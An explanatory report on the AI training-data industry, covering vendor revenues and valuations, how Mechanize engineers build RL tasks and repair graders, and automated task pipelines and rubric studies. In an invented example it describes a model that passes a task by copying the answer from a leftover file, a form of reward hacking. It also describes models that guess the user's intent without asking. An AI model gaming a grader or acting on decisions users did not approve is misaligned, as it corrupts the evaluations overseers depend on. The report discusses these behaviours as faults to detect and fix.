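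The graduate job site Handshake appears more dependent on AI training when measured by gross revenue than by net revenue, which excludes what it pays contractors. The Information reported in April 2026 that Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training was nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and $5–10 million a year earlier. About $300 million of this was left after Handshake paid its contractors, according to a summary of the report on Augment, a trading site for shares in private companies. The older recruiting business brought in about $150 million, so AI training made up almost nine tenths of the company's gross revenue and two thirds of its net revenue.

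An annualised figure, also called a run rate, is a company's latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's run rate of $2 billion in June 2026 means that it billed about $167 million that month. It had not earned $2 billion in any year. A fast-growing company's run rate exceeds its revenue over the past twelve months. Sacra puts Mercor's run rate at the end of 2025 at $760 million, more than twice its revenue for that year.

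A run rate also overstates annual revenue if it is based on an unusually good month. If Mercor's monthly revenue had risen in equal steps from $63 million in December to $167 million in June, the first half would have brought in about $740 million instead of $614 million. Much of the growth must therefore have come late in the half, and June may have been exceptional. Foody and some journalists call the run rate ARR, which in the software trade means annual recurring revenue, from subscriptions that customers have agreed to keep paying for. A lab that buys tasks one project at a time has not agreed to keep buying. Mercor nevertheless expected its run rate to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

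Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, ten times its June revenue run rate. Mercor keeps a third of that revenue, so the valuation was thirty times the amount it keeps.

### Breadth and speed, at the cost of context

The best argument for a marketplace is that it can find many kinds of expert. Foody counts more than 800 distinct occupations in the United States, and a lab that wants its model to be useful in most of them needs accountants one month and nurses the next. No company could keep specialists in all these fields on its payroll and find enough work for each, but a marketplace only has to find them when an order arrives.

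A labour marketplace can also grow very quickly. Handshake went from almost nothing to nearly $1 billion in annualised gross revenue in about a year because it already had accounts for 18 million students and graduates. Mercor had only 30 full-time employees in the United States and 20 contractors in India when its run rate reached $50 million. Costs fall just as easily, because a marketplace stops paying contractors, its largest cost, when the work stops. The contractors therefore bear most of the cost of a gap between projects, as benched programmers did in the 1990s.

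A large pool of workers also helps the vendor check quality. To find out whether a task is solvable and its rubric fair, the vendor needs qualified people who have never seen the task. Mercor found such people for all 96 tasks it tested in *APEX-Agents*. They took an average of 1.37 hours per task, or about 130 hours in total, which would cost roughly $11,000 at the average rate of pay. A team of ten who discuss their work every day would have to find outsiders to do the same test.

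The main weakness is that few contractors stay with a problem for long. *APEX-Agents* has 480 tasks and 256 contributing experts, or fewer than two tasks per expert. The experts averaged almost 13 years' experience in their professions but had little chance to become experienced at writing tasks. This is a different skill, because a good banker does not necessarily know how a model might cheat a grader. A contractor who works about six hours a week also takes six to seven weeks to match a full-time employee's weekly hours. Foody acknowledges in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that some contractors fit the work around a day job.

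Mercor records who did well on each project and uses those records to choose people for the next one. Contrary Research argues that this advantage grows with every order. But when a contract ends, a lawyer who has worked out why the customer's model keeps misreading indemnity clauses takes most of that knowledge along. The project lead has to put as much of it as possible into the guidelines, which the next group then has to read.

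Someone also has to supervise these people. When OpenAI built *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, its researchers at first reviewed every task by hand to find out which experts were consistently good. They trained those experts as reviewers but kept checking tasks the reviewers had approved. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of everyday consumer tasks, needed at least three rounds of human review: by another task writer, by a trained lead and by a third expert who signed off the result. Each round costs money, and the best writers write fewer tasks once they are promoted to reviewers. If review takes three of the ten hours in the corporate law example, it costs $450 per task, almost as much as the $500 that Mercor keeps.

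Small companies also have to review their work, and none of these benchmarks compares the cost of supervising many occasional contractors with the cost of supervising a few permanent staff. Newcomers probably need more supervision, but how much more is unknown, and that difference would largely determine which model is cheaper.

### How marketplaces are adopting agents

Marketplaces are trying to reduce these costs with AI. Mercor began by automating recruitment, and now also gives experts an assistant that answers questions about a rollout, such as where the model went wrong. Models are also taking over some of the review. For LifeVal, one model attempted each task and a second decided whether a failure was due to the rubric, the prompt, the simulated environment or the first model itself. The second model then proposed a correction, which a person accepted or rejected. For GDPval, OpenAI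 also used models to flag tasks that looked too simple or had no files attached, and told its experts to treat the results as suggestions. Handshake instead bought Cleanlab, a company that specialises in data quality, for $30 million in January 2026.

Mercor has bought two companies that build RL environments. It acquired the first, Sepal AI, in February 2026, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that advised on the purchase. Sepal also made benchmarks and training data, so its business overlapped with Mercor's.

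The second was Deeptune, a New York startup that makes working imitations of office software such as Slack and Salesforce. It had about 20 employees, according to AllMind's *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A*, a summary of a Fortune report from March 2026. In two years they had recreated hundreds of business applications. Fortune (2026) described the established data-labelling companies as racing to build such environments themselves. Major labs were reportedly considering spending more than a billion dollars on them.

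Mercor was already a Deeptune customer when it announced on 9 July that it would buy the company. Deeptune builds the software in which a model works, and Mercor's experts write the tasks and the graders (Foody, 2026, *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*). The acquisition could improve Mercor's gross margin, because a copy of Salesforce, once built, can serve thousands of tasks for many customers, while experts have to write each new task.

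Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, had invested his own money in Deeptune about three months before Mercor acquired it. He told Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, that a possible acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing. The companies did not disclose the price, so outsiders cannot tell what he gained as a seller or whether Mercor paid a fair amount. Foody also told Lazarus that Mercor was already the market leader in RL environments, but Surge, Turing and many startups sell them too, and nobody has published comparable sales figures.

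The purchase makes the two business models harder to tell apart. Deeptune was a small company of engineers that sold finished software, and its whole team now works inside a marketplace with tens of thousands of contractors. Mercor evidently decided that its existing staff could not build such software as quickly. Deeptune gained access to experts in hundreds of fields, whom its 20 employees could hardly have recruited themselves.

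On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. The investors included the chip maker Nvidia and the software companies Salesforce and Zoom. Part of the money went to employees who sold their shares. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, notes that the company has not said how much, so the amount left for the business is unknown. Mercor plans to spend that money on research, evaluation and more environments. It also plans to sell to ordinary companies as well as to the few labs that now provide most of its revenue.

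In the same announcement, Foody wrote that Mercor spends "3x as much on inference as on employee salaries". Inference means running a trained model. Employee salaries exclude payments to the experts, who are independent contractors, so the comparison does not mean that Mercor spends more on AI than on people. At June's rate of revenue, experts receive about $1.3 billion a year. If "salaries" included that sum, Mercor would be spending about $4 billion a year on inference, twice its gross revenue.

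The margin for the second quarter of 2026 also sets a rough upper limit on Mercor's spending on AI models and employees. Of each $100 invoice, $67 goes to direct costs, mostly experts' pay, and $33 is left. If Mercor spent all $33 on inference and salaries in the ratio Foody gives, about $25 would go to AI models and $8 to employees. The real amounts must be lower, unless Mercor runs at a loss or counts some of the inference as a direct cost. Experts therefore probably cost Mercor well over twice as much as AI models do.

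Foody says that the spending on inference "pays for itself" by making his staff better at their jobs, but gives no figures. The gross margin rose in 2026, as it would if agents saved experts' time, but higher prices or more sales of ready-made datasets would also have raised it. He also suggests that if the ratio holds as AI spreads, the whole economy could grow at close to double-digit rates. Mercor is a poor basis for that forecast because its payroll is unusually small for its revenue and it has to run models repeatedly to test the tasks it sells.

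## How a small expert team builds training tasks with AI agents

At Mechanize, a single engineer takes each task from the first idea to a finished grader in about a week, whereas Mercor spreads a large order over dozens of contractors. Mechanize describes the work in *What working at Mechanize is like*, a guide for job applicants. The guide is meant to attract staff, so it probably shows the process at its best, but it openly describes how graders go wrong. Mechanize had about 35 employees in August 2026, up from about 20 in April, when it published the job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* (2026).

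Mechanize's engineers write little code themselves, because the company considers people too slow at it. They spend most of the day instructing coding agents, which build features, write tests and analyse other agents' attempts at a training task. An invented example of a task built around a company's expense software shows how the engineer and the agents divide the work.

### Finding something models cannot do

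Almost anything that coding agents struggle with could become a task. Mechanize finds it more efficient to identify a specific weakness and design a task around it than to try ideas at random. It prefers tasks that are difficult in several ways. In one of its examples, the model must question a simulated colleague at length to find a subtle display fault.

New employees usually start with tasks that are too easy because they underestimate how much an agent can fix when it can try repeatedly and see the result each time. The company advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.

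Suppose an engineer notices that coding agents tend to guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. The engineer's first idea for a task is adding a date filter to the expense software, but an agent does this correctly within minutes. In the harder version, a finance manager wants a monthly export of expenses for the accounting system. The request is unclear about whether an expense belongs to the month in which the employee spent the money or the month in which the manager approved it. The company also has offices in three countries, so every label on the screen exists in three languages. To succeed, the model has to ask the manager which month to use, find its way around a large, unfamiliar program, and follow that program's conventions.

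At this stage, agents can try rough versions of a task to show which ones are too easy. Mechanize largely lets its engineers decide which weakness is worth a week's work, as long as the task exposes a real gap in an important capability.

### Building the task and its grader

Agents build most of the task. In the example, one agent puts the expense software into a container, a sealed package with everything the program needs to run. Another fills the database with 5,000 invented expenses. A third writes the export, so there is a correct solution to compare with. A language model plays the finance manager and answers questions in a chat window.

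The engineer decides what the manager knows and when she tells the model. In this task, expenses count in the month they are approved, but she says so only in answer to a question. The engineer also has to check the agent's export carefully, because a mistake in it would make every later score wrong.

Mechanize tests for this ability when it hires. According to its *How we interview software engineers*, candidates have three hours to build a web application, preferably with AI tools, and then answer an engineer's questions about the code for an hour. The company wants people who notice when a solution "is brittle, incomplete, or only works by accident". It used to give more weight to quick recall of technical facts, but changed the interview as it learned what predicted performance on the job.

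The grader usually has two parts. The first is a set of ordinary tests, which an agent can write. In the example, the tests request the expenses for March and check the total. The second is a rubric that another AI model applies to the finished work. In the example, the rubric has three criteria: the model doing the task asked the manager which date counts, translated the new labels into all three languages, and updated the program's documentation. The first criterion rules out a model that guessed the right date without asking. A rollout passes only if it satisfies the tests and the whole rubric.

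Tests are reliable, but they often work only if the prompt prescribes details that a real manager would never mention. A model with a rubric can accept a good solution that nobody foresaw, but it may mark the same work differently from one run to the next. The engineer decides which requirements belong in the tests and which in the rubric.

Mercor's Brendan Foody argues that models should not write the rubric alone. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he says a model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them wrong, which is too unreliable for training. Foody sells experts' time, but he concedes that some coding tasks are an exception.

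### Reading the failures

The engineer now has a frontier model attempt the task 20 times, and it fails every time. The task may be hard, or the grader may be broken. To find out which, an agent reads the transcripts (the full records of what the model did) and groups the failures by cause. The engineer then reads enough of the transcripts to check the grouping.

In 14 rollouts, the model never contacted the manager and used the date the employee spent the money. Mechanize wants failures like these, in which a model independently makes an important decision that its users would not have approved.

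In four others, the model asked the manager and built a correct export, but still scored zero. A program requests the export through a web address that contains two dates, each with a label called a query parameter. The tests used the labels "start_date" and "end_date", but the model had chosen "from" and "to", which work just as well. Its export therefore ignored the dates in the tests' requests and returned the expenses for the whole year. The model could not have learned which labels the tests would use from the prompt or the existing code.

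In the last two rollouts, the export was also correct. The prompt's instruction was to "push its work to the main branch when done", and the model made its own copy of the code repository, called a fork, and pushed the work to the main branch there. The grader checked the original repository, found no changes and gave a zero.

Both faults are on the guide's list of failures that Mechanize wants to avoid. They are easy to miss because the scores look like those of a hard task. An agent might report that four exports "returned the wrong total", which is true but blames the model. The engineer has to work out what information was available to the model at each point, so Mechanize lists reading comprehension and theory of mind (the ability to see a situation as someone else does) among the skills the job requires.

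### Repairing the grader

The engineer could repair the first fault in three ways. The engineer could state the labels in the prompt, though this would make the request less natural. Or the engineer could have the tests open the web page and click the export button as a user would. The labels would then no longer matter, but such tests are slower and break more easily. Finally, the engineer could change the expense software so that all its existing exports use "start_date" and "end_date". A careful programmer would then check those exports and use the same labels, and a model that chose others would deserve to lose marks. Mechanize counts ignoring a program's conventions as a genuine failure, so whether it is fair to fail a model for its labels depends on whether it could have found out which ones to use.

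Since the task is mainly about asking the manager, the engineer states the labels in the prompt. To address the second fault, the prompt now gives the exact repository and branch. An agent makes the changes, and the model attempts the new version another 20 times.

This time, five rollouts pass. The engineer reads these too, finds that in one of them the model copied the correct total from a file an agent had left in the container, and deletes the file. The AI grader has also passed the same translations once and failed them another time, so an ordinary test now checks that each new label appears in all three language files. In a third round of 20 rollouts, four pass. A competent programmer would have avoided all 16 failures. In 13 of them the model did not ask the manager, and in three it wrote the labels only in English.

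These repairs take up most of the week. Each round depends on the last, and a single attempt by a frontier model may take a long time, so some engineers start a second task while they wait. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" just to check a task for reward hacking. The engineer submits the finished task with a written explanation of why models fail at it, and the company reviews both.

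### One owner or a chain of contractors

To recognise the fault with the labels, the engineer had to know what the task was meant to test. In a chain of contractors, one person might write the prompt, another the tests, and a third review the transcripts. The reviewer would see a failed test and perhaps a page of guidelines, but might not know whether the label was a deliberate requirement. The reviewer could let the fault through or send a question back and wait, whereas one person responsible for the whole task can decide at once.

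An engineer who builds a task every week also learns how current models fail, and can use this knowledge in the next task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that labs would come to prefer tasks from full-time experts who spend months building up such context. In their earlier attack on "sweatshop data", Besiroglu and colleagues had expected the tasks themselves to need months of work. A year later, Mechanize's typical task takes a week, so its engineers build up months of experience over many tasks. A contractor who stayed with one vendor long enough could gain the same experience.

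Supervision may also be simpler. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer lab asked how a vendor can make sure its contractors are not "just using LLMs". Mechanize does not have to police this, because the job is to use language models, and it can judge the finished task.

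But single ownership has drawbacks. People who write a prompt know what they meant, so they are less likely to notice when it is ambiguous. A marketplace can easily find someone who has never seen the task to attempt it. Mechanize also judges its engineers mainly by how many tasks they finish each month, which gives them a reason to stop repairing a grader too early, so the company's review has to catch the remaining faults. Nobody has published a comparison of tasks made in these two ways, so the case for a single owner rests on reasoning about the work and on the claims of a company that sells tasks made this way.

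The method also becomes harder to sustain as a company grows. Mechanize checks on new employees every day and on established ones once or twice a week, so rapid hiring takes up the time of its most experienced people. Its engineers can judge software, but for tasks in medicine or tax law it would need doctors or accountants who are equally good at directing agents. Mechanize calls the one-owner system the most effective only for tasks about as complex as today's. It expects future tasks to need teams of engineers, which would bring back some of the handovers it now avoids.

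### About a thousand tasks a year

Some of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees do work other than building tasks. Six of the eight positions on its careers page are for such staff, including a recruiter, a lawyer and an office concierge. If 25 people each finished one task a week for 46 weeks, the company would make 1,150 tasks a year. The total would be about 740 with 20 builders who lose a fifth of their time to shared software and abandoned ideas, or 1,380 with 30 builders who lose no time.

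Labs can use far more tasks than that. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks, which would take Mechanize about 21 years to make. DeepSeek extracted them from the code-sharing site GitHub, a process that can run with little human involvement. To supply the lab in Foody's example, which buys 50,000 tasks a month, a vendor would need about 13,000 engineers each making one task a week. However, some of Mercor's tasks take an expert only a few hours, so its task counts are not directly comparable with Mechanize's.

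The number of tasks is also a poor measure of what a lab gains from them. Foody told a Sequoia Capital audience that Mercor trained the Chinese model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks and that the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. A team like Mechanize's could make 1,800 tasks in about 19 months. Mercor built both the training tasks and the legal benchmark, so the improvement in real legal work may be smaller, although Foody says scores also rose on OpenAI's GDPval. A thousand good tasks a year may well be enough to improve a model in one field, but they cannot cover the hundreds of occupations the largest labs want to include.

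Small companies could produce more if agents did more of the checking. Mechanize already automates some of it to save its reviewers' time. For now, supply seems to fall short of demand. Idler, another small maker of coding environments, says in Y Combinator's *Jobs at Idler* that demand is "outpacing our capacity to deliver". The source is a recruitment page, but a founder interviewed by Barber and Denain also said that revenue was limited by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

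### How typical Mechanize is

Mechanize is a typical size for a company that sells RL environments, but it works in an unusual way. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Usually, software engineers build the environment, while contractors from the relevant profession devise the tasks and often help to grade them. Some companies that copy websites hire developers overseas to do it. Mechanize can give the whole job to one person partly because its tasks are about software, so the engineer is also the expert.

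Fleet is a startup that sells working copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel. According to Sacra's *Fleet*, a customer chooses a process, such as handling an insurance claim that passes through several programs. Fleet's engineers reproduce the programs and their data, and write software that generates tasks and checks the results. AI agents then attempt the process repeatedly, with different data and dates each time, while people watch for failures and unusual cases. Fleet has also advertised for part-time experts to design finance tasks and write the rubrics, according to Fleet AI's *Intern*.

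This arrangement is easier to expand than Mechanize's because Fleet can reuse each copied program. The Information reported that Fleet's annualised revenue had grown from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million, citing a person with knowledge of the company's funding talks. Fleet calculates the figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so a few large orders could account for much of the growth.

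Halluminate builds environments for financial work. Its *RL Environments for Financial Services* announced the *Westworld Finance Diligence Bench*, a set of 88 problems about checking a company before buying it. Finance professionals who work on such deals wrote and reviewed every problem, using anonymised data from real transactions.

Two companies make products closer to Mechanize's. Bespoke Labs simulates whole software firms, including their code, error logs, support tickets, emails and Slack conversations, as Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Proximal builds coding environments and, according to Simplify's *Proximal*, uses AI assistants to build them faster.

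AfterQuery has an even smaller staff than Mechanize, at about 30 people, but its platform lists nearly 100,000 outside professionals, according to 智东西's *两个00后给英伟达供数据，估值215亿* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on a Forbes report. The employees do some of the same work as Mechanize's. AfterQuery's job advertisement *Environment Engineers* describes a role designing datasets and rubrics and working out why models fail. The outside professionals complete an interview and a skills test before AfterQuery invites them to projects, much as at Mercor. Like Surge, AfterQuery therefore has a small staff but runs a large labour marketplace. Investors valued it at $3.2 billion in September 2026, over ten times its valuation in April.

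Snorkel AI shows that a company need not be small to use agents heavily. Founded in 2019, it first sold software tools and now works with tens of thousands of experts in fields such as programming, law and medicine. 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes a division of labour similar to Mechanize's. Snorkel's experts design the scenarios and grading criteria, and thousands of specialised AI models do much of the checking. The company mainly sells the finished data, and its annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year. If the description is accurate, a company can have agents check the work without making one engineer responsible for each task.

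### Datacurve, a difficult case

Datacurve is the hardest of these companies to classify. It sells only coding data and follows nearly the same steps as Mechanize, but with more than 14,000 outside engineers. Sacra's *Datacurve* describes a process in which the company first uses its private benchmarks to find the programming skills a customer's model lacks. It turns each gap into a "quest" on its platform, Shipd, where engineers compete for a bounty. Automated tests check the submissions, a human reviewer approves them, and the customer receives finished data or a complete environment with tests.

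Datacurve pays for results, not hours. Sacra's *Datacurve Targeted Model Error Correction* likens the company to a "debugging factory" and says it sells more than raw labour. A small expert company offers its customers specialists who find a weakness in a model and deliver data to correct it.

Engineers who work on Datacurve's quests can't change the tests that grade their work, while Mechanize's engineers can. If the expense task were a quest and its tests required the label "start_date", an engineer who wrote a correct export with other labels could fail the tests and lose the bounty. A Mechanize engineer would fix the tests and earn a salary while doing so. Datacurve's reviewers may catch such faults, but they know the solution less well than the engineer who wrote it.

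Sacra calls Datacurve a marketplace and lists bounties and the cost of running the platform as its main expenses. Datacurve takes on more outside engineers when orders grow and pays fewer bounties when orders fall. It is therefore best described as a labour marketplace that specialises in code, although its engineers choose their own projects and its customers never buy the engineers' time.

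## Which steps of data production can be automated

Mechanize, Mercor and Snorkel all use AI to make training data but leave different parts of the work to people. It helps to distinguish three degrees of automation.

At the lowest degree of automation, an expert uses AI tools. At Mechanize, for example, agents write most of the code, while an engineer chooses the weakness to target, decides what counts as success and works out why attempts fail. At the middle degree, AI produces the data and experts check it. For the LifeVal benchmark, a model proposed corrections that a person accepted or rejected. The reviewer needs to know what good work looks like and be willing to reject plausible mistakes. At the highest degree, a pipeline (a chain of programs and AI models) also checks its own output and discards what fails. People design the pipeline, choose its input material and perhaps inspect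 samples of the output.

People who check AI drafts are easily swayed by them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy, and showed some of them labels suggested by an AI model. On the main dataset, workers without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Workers who saw the AI's labels felt more confident and often adopted them. The AI's measured accuracy rose when it was scored against the resulting labels.

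These workers were not experts, and the themes were open to interpretation, so a lawyer checking a citation may well do better. Still, a high approval rate from a vendor's reviewers is weak evidence that its AI drafts are good.

### Mining old code changes

Data production is easiest to automate fully in software because programmers already write tests for their own code. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns past work on GitHub into training tasks without any manual step.

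The process starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, each linked to a written report of a problem. A filter keeps the about 153,400 that the program's maintainers accepted and that resolved a single problem, changed one to 15 files, and added or altered a test.

A language model then reads each project's setup files and writes instructions for installing it. If the installation fails, the model reads the error messages and tries again. It succeeds for at least one task in only 31% of the projects, so this step eliminates many candidates.

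The pipeline then checks that each task is valid by running the tests from the pull request before and after applying the original programmer's fix. It accepts the task only if at least one test fails before the fix and all tests pass after it. This shows that the task has a solution and that the tests can detect it. The pipeline ends up with 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original pull requests. Such a low yield would be prohibitively expensive if people had to be paid to sort the candidates, but automated sorting costs little.

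The validity test cannot detect tests that are too strict. In the invented expense task, correct exports failed because the tests required particular labels, but the reference solution used those labels and would have passed. To find such faults, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgements of similar tasks. It was right about whether the tests were fair in 67% of 413 cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It was right about whether the problem report was clear enough in 79%, slightly below the same baseline. The pipeline attaches these judgements to the tasks and leaves users to remove the bad tasks. It therefore mostly doesn't settle whether a failure is the fault of the model attempting the task or of the grader, the question that took up most of the Mechanize engineer's week.

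The pipeline also depends on a lot of earlier human work. Programmers wrote the problem reports, fixes and tests for their own purposes, and a lab can mine them without paying for them.

### Planting bugs in working software

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order by getting a program running first and then breaking it. An agent installs the latest version of a Python project and runs its tests. A researcher checks the installation and keeps the project if more than 80% of the tests pass.

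The pipeline creates bugs in several ways. A model may insert a mistake into a function, or rewrite the function from its description alone, which often introduces a mistake by accident. A model can also undo an old improvement. A simple program makes random changes, such as deleting a loop, and another step combines several small bugs into a harder one. The pipeline keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one test that used to pass. A model then writes a realistic bug report from the change and the test output.

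About half of the candidates qualified, giving 50,137 tasks from 128 projects. The work took one researcher about 20 hours and cost $1,360 in computing, or roughly three cents per task. That sum includes bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks, and reports for the rest would have raised the cost to about five cents per task. However, the typical planted bug affects about five lines of code, so these tasks are much smaller than the ones that take a Mechanize engineer a week.

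Yang and colleagues also trained copies of a small model on tasks made in different ways and measured the share of real problems each copy could solve on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The copy trained on tasks made by undoing earlier improvements to the code solved 9.2%, compared with 8.8% for rewritten functions, 8.6% for random changes and 5.7% for deliberately inserted mistakes, with margins of error of up to 1.8 points. In a separate comparison using 600 tasks, training with bug reports written by a model gave 7.7% and training with the original human reports gave 7.8%, so a model can evidently write this kind of prompt as well as people do.

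A larger model improved from 6.8% to 40.2% after training on 5,016 successful solutions to SWE-smith tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, wrote those solutions, so the gain reflects its skill as well as the quality of the tasks.

Real bugs may still be worth more than planted ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a model did slightly better when trained on *SWE-Gym*, a much smaller set of tasks from real projects, than when trained on SWE-smith. Training on a new set of mined tasks raised another model's score from 22% to 64%. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make planted bugs more realistic by training a model on real fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into the kinds of faulty code that programmers write. Kourabi and Patel think frontier labs probably combine the two approaches, mining a project's history first and then planting more bugs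 in the same code.

### Building the whole environment

Most office software has no public record of problems and tested fixes, so a pipeline has to generate the tasks and often the software too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how DeepSeek did this. The table shows the agent tasks on which the lab trained the model.

| Kind of task | Number | Software | Prompts |
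|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real | From existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | From existing sources |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

Only the general tasks, about 5% of the total, are entirely artificial. To make one about travel, an agent collects information on hotels, restaurants and attractions in a database. It writes small lookup tools, then proposes an easy task with two programs, one that solves the task and one that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent corrects one of the programs. The solving program may use only the lookup tools, not the database itself, which ensures that a model with the same tools can complete the task. The agent then makes the task harder and repeats the process.

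DeepSeek had its model attempt each candidate task up to 100 times and discarded those the model never solved, leaving 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. One of these is to plan a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget that depends on the price of the hotel. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can check one instantly.

The model that generated the tasks, an experimental version of V3.2, solved only 12% of a sample of 50 on its first attempt, and the best closed model solved 62%. Reinforcement learning on this small generated set alone improved results on three benchmarks of tool use, whereas training only on the much larger sets of real search and code material did not.

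Researchers have since built larger collections of environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 generated environments with their own databases, and reports that models trained only in them did well on three outside benchmarks. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,465 environments generated from reusable parts, so a fix to one part, such as adding a missing tool, applies to every environment that uses it. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on data from these environments raised one model's score on an office automation benchmark from 16% to 32%. Reinforcement learning raised a newer model's score from 37.6% to 40.3%. Because the training methods also differed, these results do not show whether better models gain less from such tasks.

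Adapting existing environments also works. *EnvHarness* (2026) reports gains of up to 6.5 points in reinforcement learning from adding interchangeable components to existing environments. It criticises pipelines that generate new environments for being tied to a single domain.

Pipelines can also make tasks harder automatically. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes software that built harder tasks over 15 rounds. The share that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved within four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%. The paper attributes this drop to greater difficulty, but a low score alone cannot rule out broken tasks. Tasks that a model solves this rarely are also of little use for training it.

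*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a technical report from September 2026, is the best evidence that a leading lab can automate checking. One agent selects a code project and designs a task. Another builds it and removes any traces of the answer. Several more agents attempt the task, and an inspector reads their transcripts, looking for factual errors, unfair tests and opportunities for reward hacking. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek also improves its model's ability to construct tasks by rewarding it for ones that are difficult and correct, but still calls that ability "far from perfect". The lab used standard training methods and attributes essentially all of the improvement in post-training to better data and environments.

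Even in this pipeline, people supply the raw material. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use the model in their daily work and send back their sessions, and staff report its failures. The pipeline then builds tasks around those failures. A lab with thousands of users among its own staff and partners gets this material without paying a vendor. An outside company has to recruit people who know the work. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), for example, semiconductor experts reviewed realistic work scenarios before software turned them into environments.

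DeepSeek also relied on people to measure the result. For a coding test in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than 50 of the company's engineers supplied about 200 tasks from their own work, and people wrote the scoring rubrics. Only 30 tasks passed quality control.

### Can a model write the rubric?

A pipeline needs a rubric for work such as a legal memo. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics and that labs focused on buying human-made data.

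*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters who writes a rubric. AI judges had to pick the better answer in 1,147 pairs for which people had already chosen. Each judge worked without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with one written by people who had seen only the question. All seven judges were more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 percentage points. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 55% of the time with its own rubrics and 83% with human ones, while random guessing would give 50%. Generating more rubrics or revising them barely helped.

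In one example, a user asks how much "120000 for 30 year" will yield in savings but gives no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric rewarded a calculation, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Training on that rubric would have taught a model to guess instead of asking, which is the habit the expense task was meant to correct.

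The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Training experiments find a smaller gap. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a Scale AI study, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model on 3,500 medical questions from HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 others. The copy trained with human rubrics scored 34.8%. The copy trained with rubrics by a model that could consult a reference answer scored 35.9%, and the one trained with rubrics by a model without a reference answer scored 32.0%. A difference of one point is too small to mean much, so the model's rubrics were about as good as the human ones when it had a reference answer.

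The results may differ because a small model's attempts often vary in obvious ways that even a mediocre rubric can detect, whereas *RubricBench* consists of comparisons that are hard to judge. If so, human rubrics will matter more as models improve and their mistakes become subtler.

Other comparisons suggest that models can miss the specific things a rubric is meant to assess. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured the general aim of HealthBench's rubrics but not the detailed clinical criteria. For one set of school science answers in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), the human rubric counted how many scientific questions a pupil had raised, while the model's version rewarded depth of understanding. Both rubrics are reasonable, and choosing between them requires knowing the purpose of the exercise.

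*RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, reports results more favourable to models. On 200 cases, scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those from a human-revised rubric about as much as they differed between GPT-5.1's own repeated attempts. The human-revised rubric was generally stricter. However, people revised a draft instead of writing their own rubric, and Schroeder's experiment suggests that a draft can influence its reviewers.

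Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, almost closed the gap on *RubricBench*. A model compares good and bad answers to many questions and proposes criteria that tell them apart, instead of describing a good answer in general terms. The system stores these criteria and chooses up to six for each new question. To compare two answers, it calculates

*F* = Σ αᵢ × *w*ᵢ × *z*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ records which answer does better on criterion *i*, *w*ᵢ is how much the criterion generally matters, and αᵢ is how relevant it is to the question. If *F* is positive, the first answer wins. The system then looks for pairs that it gets wrong or barely gets right, and adds criteria to separate them.

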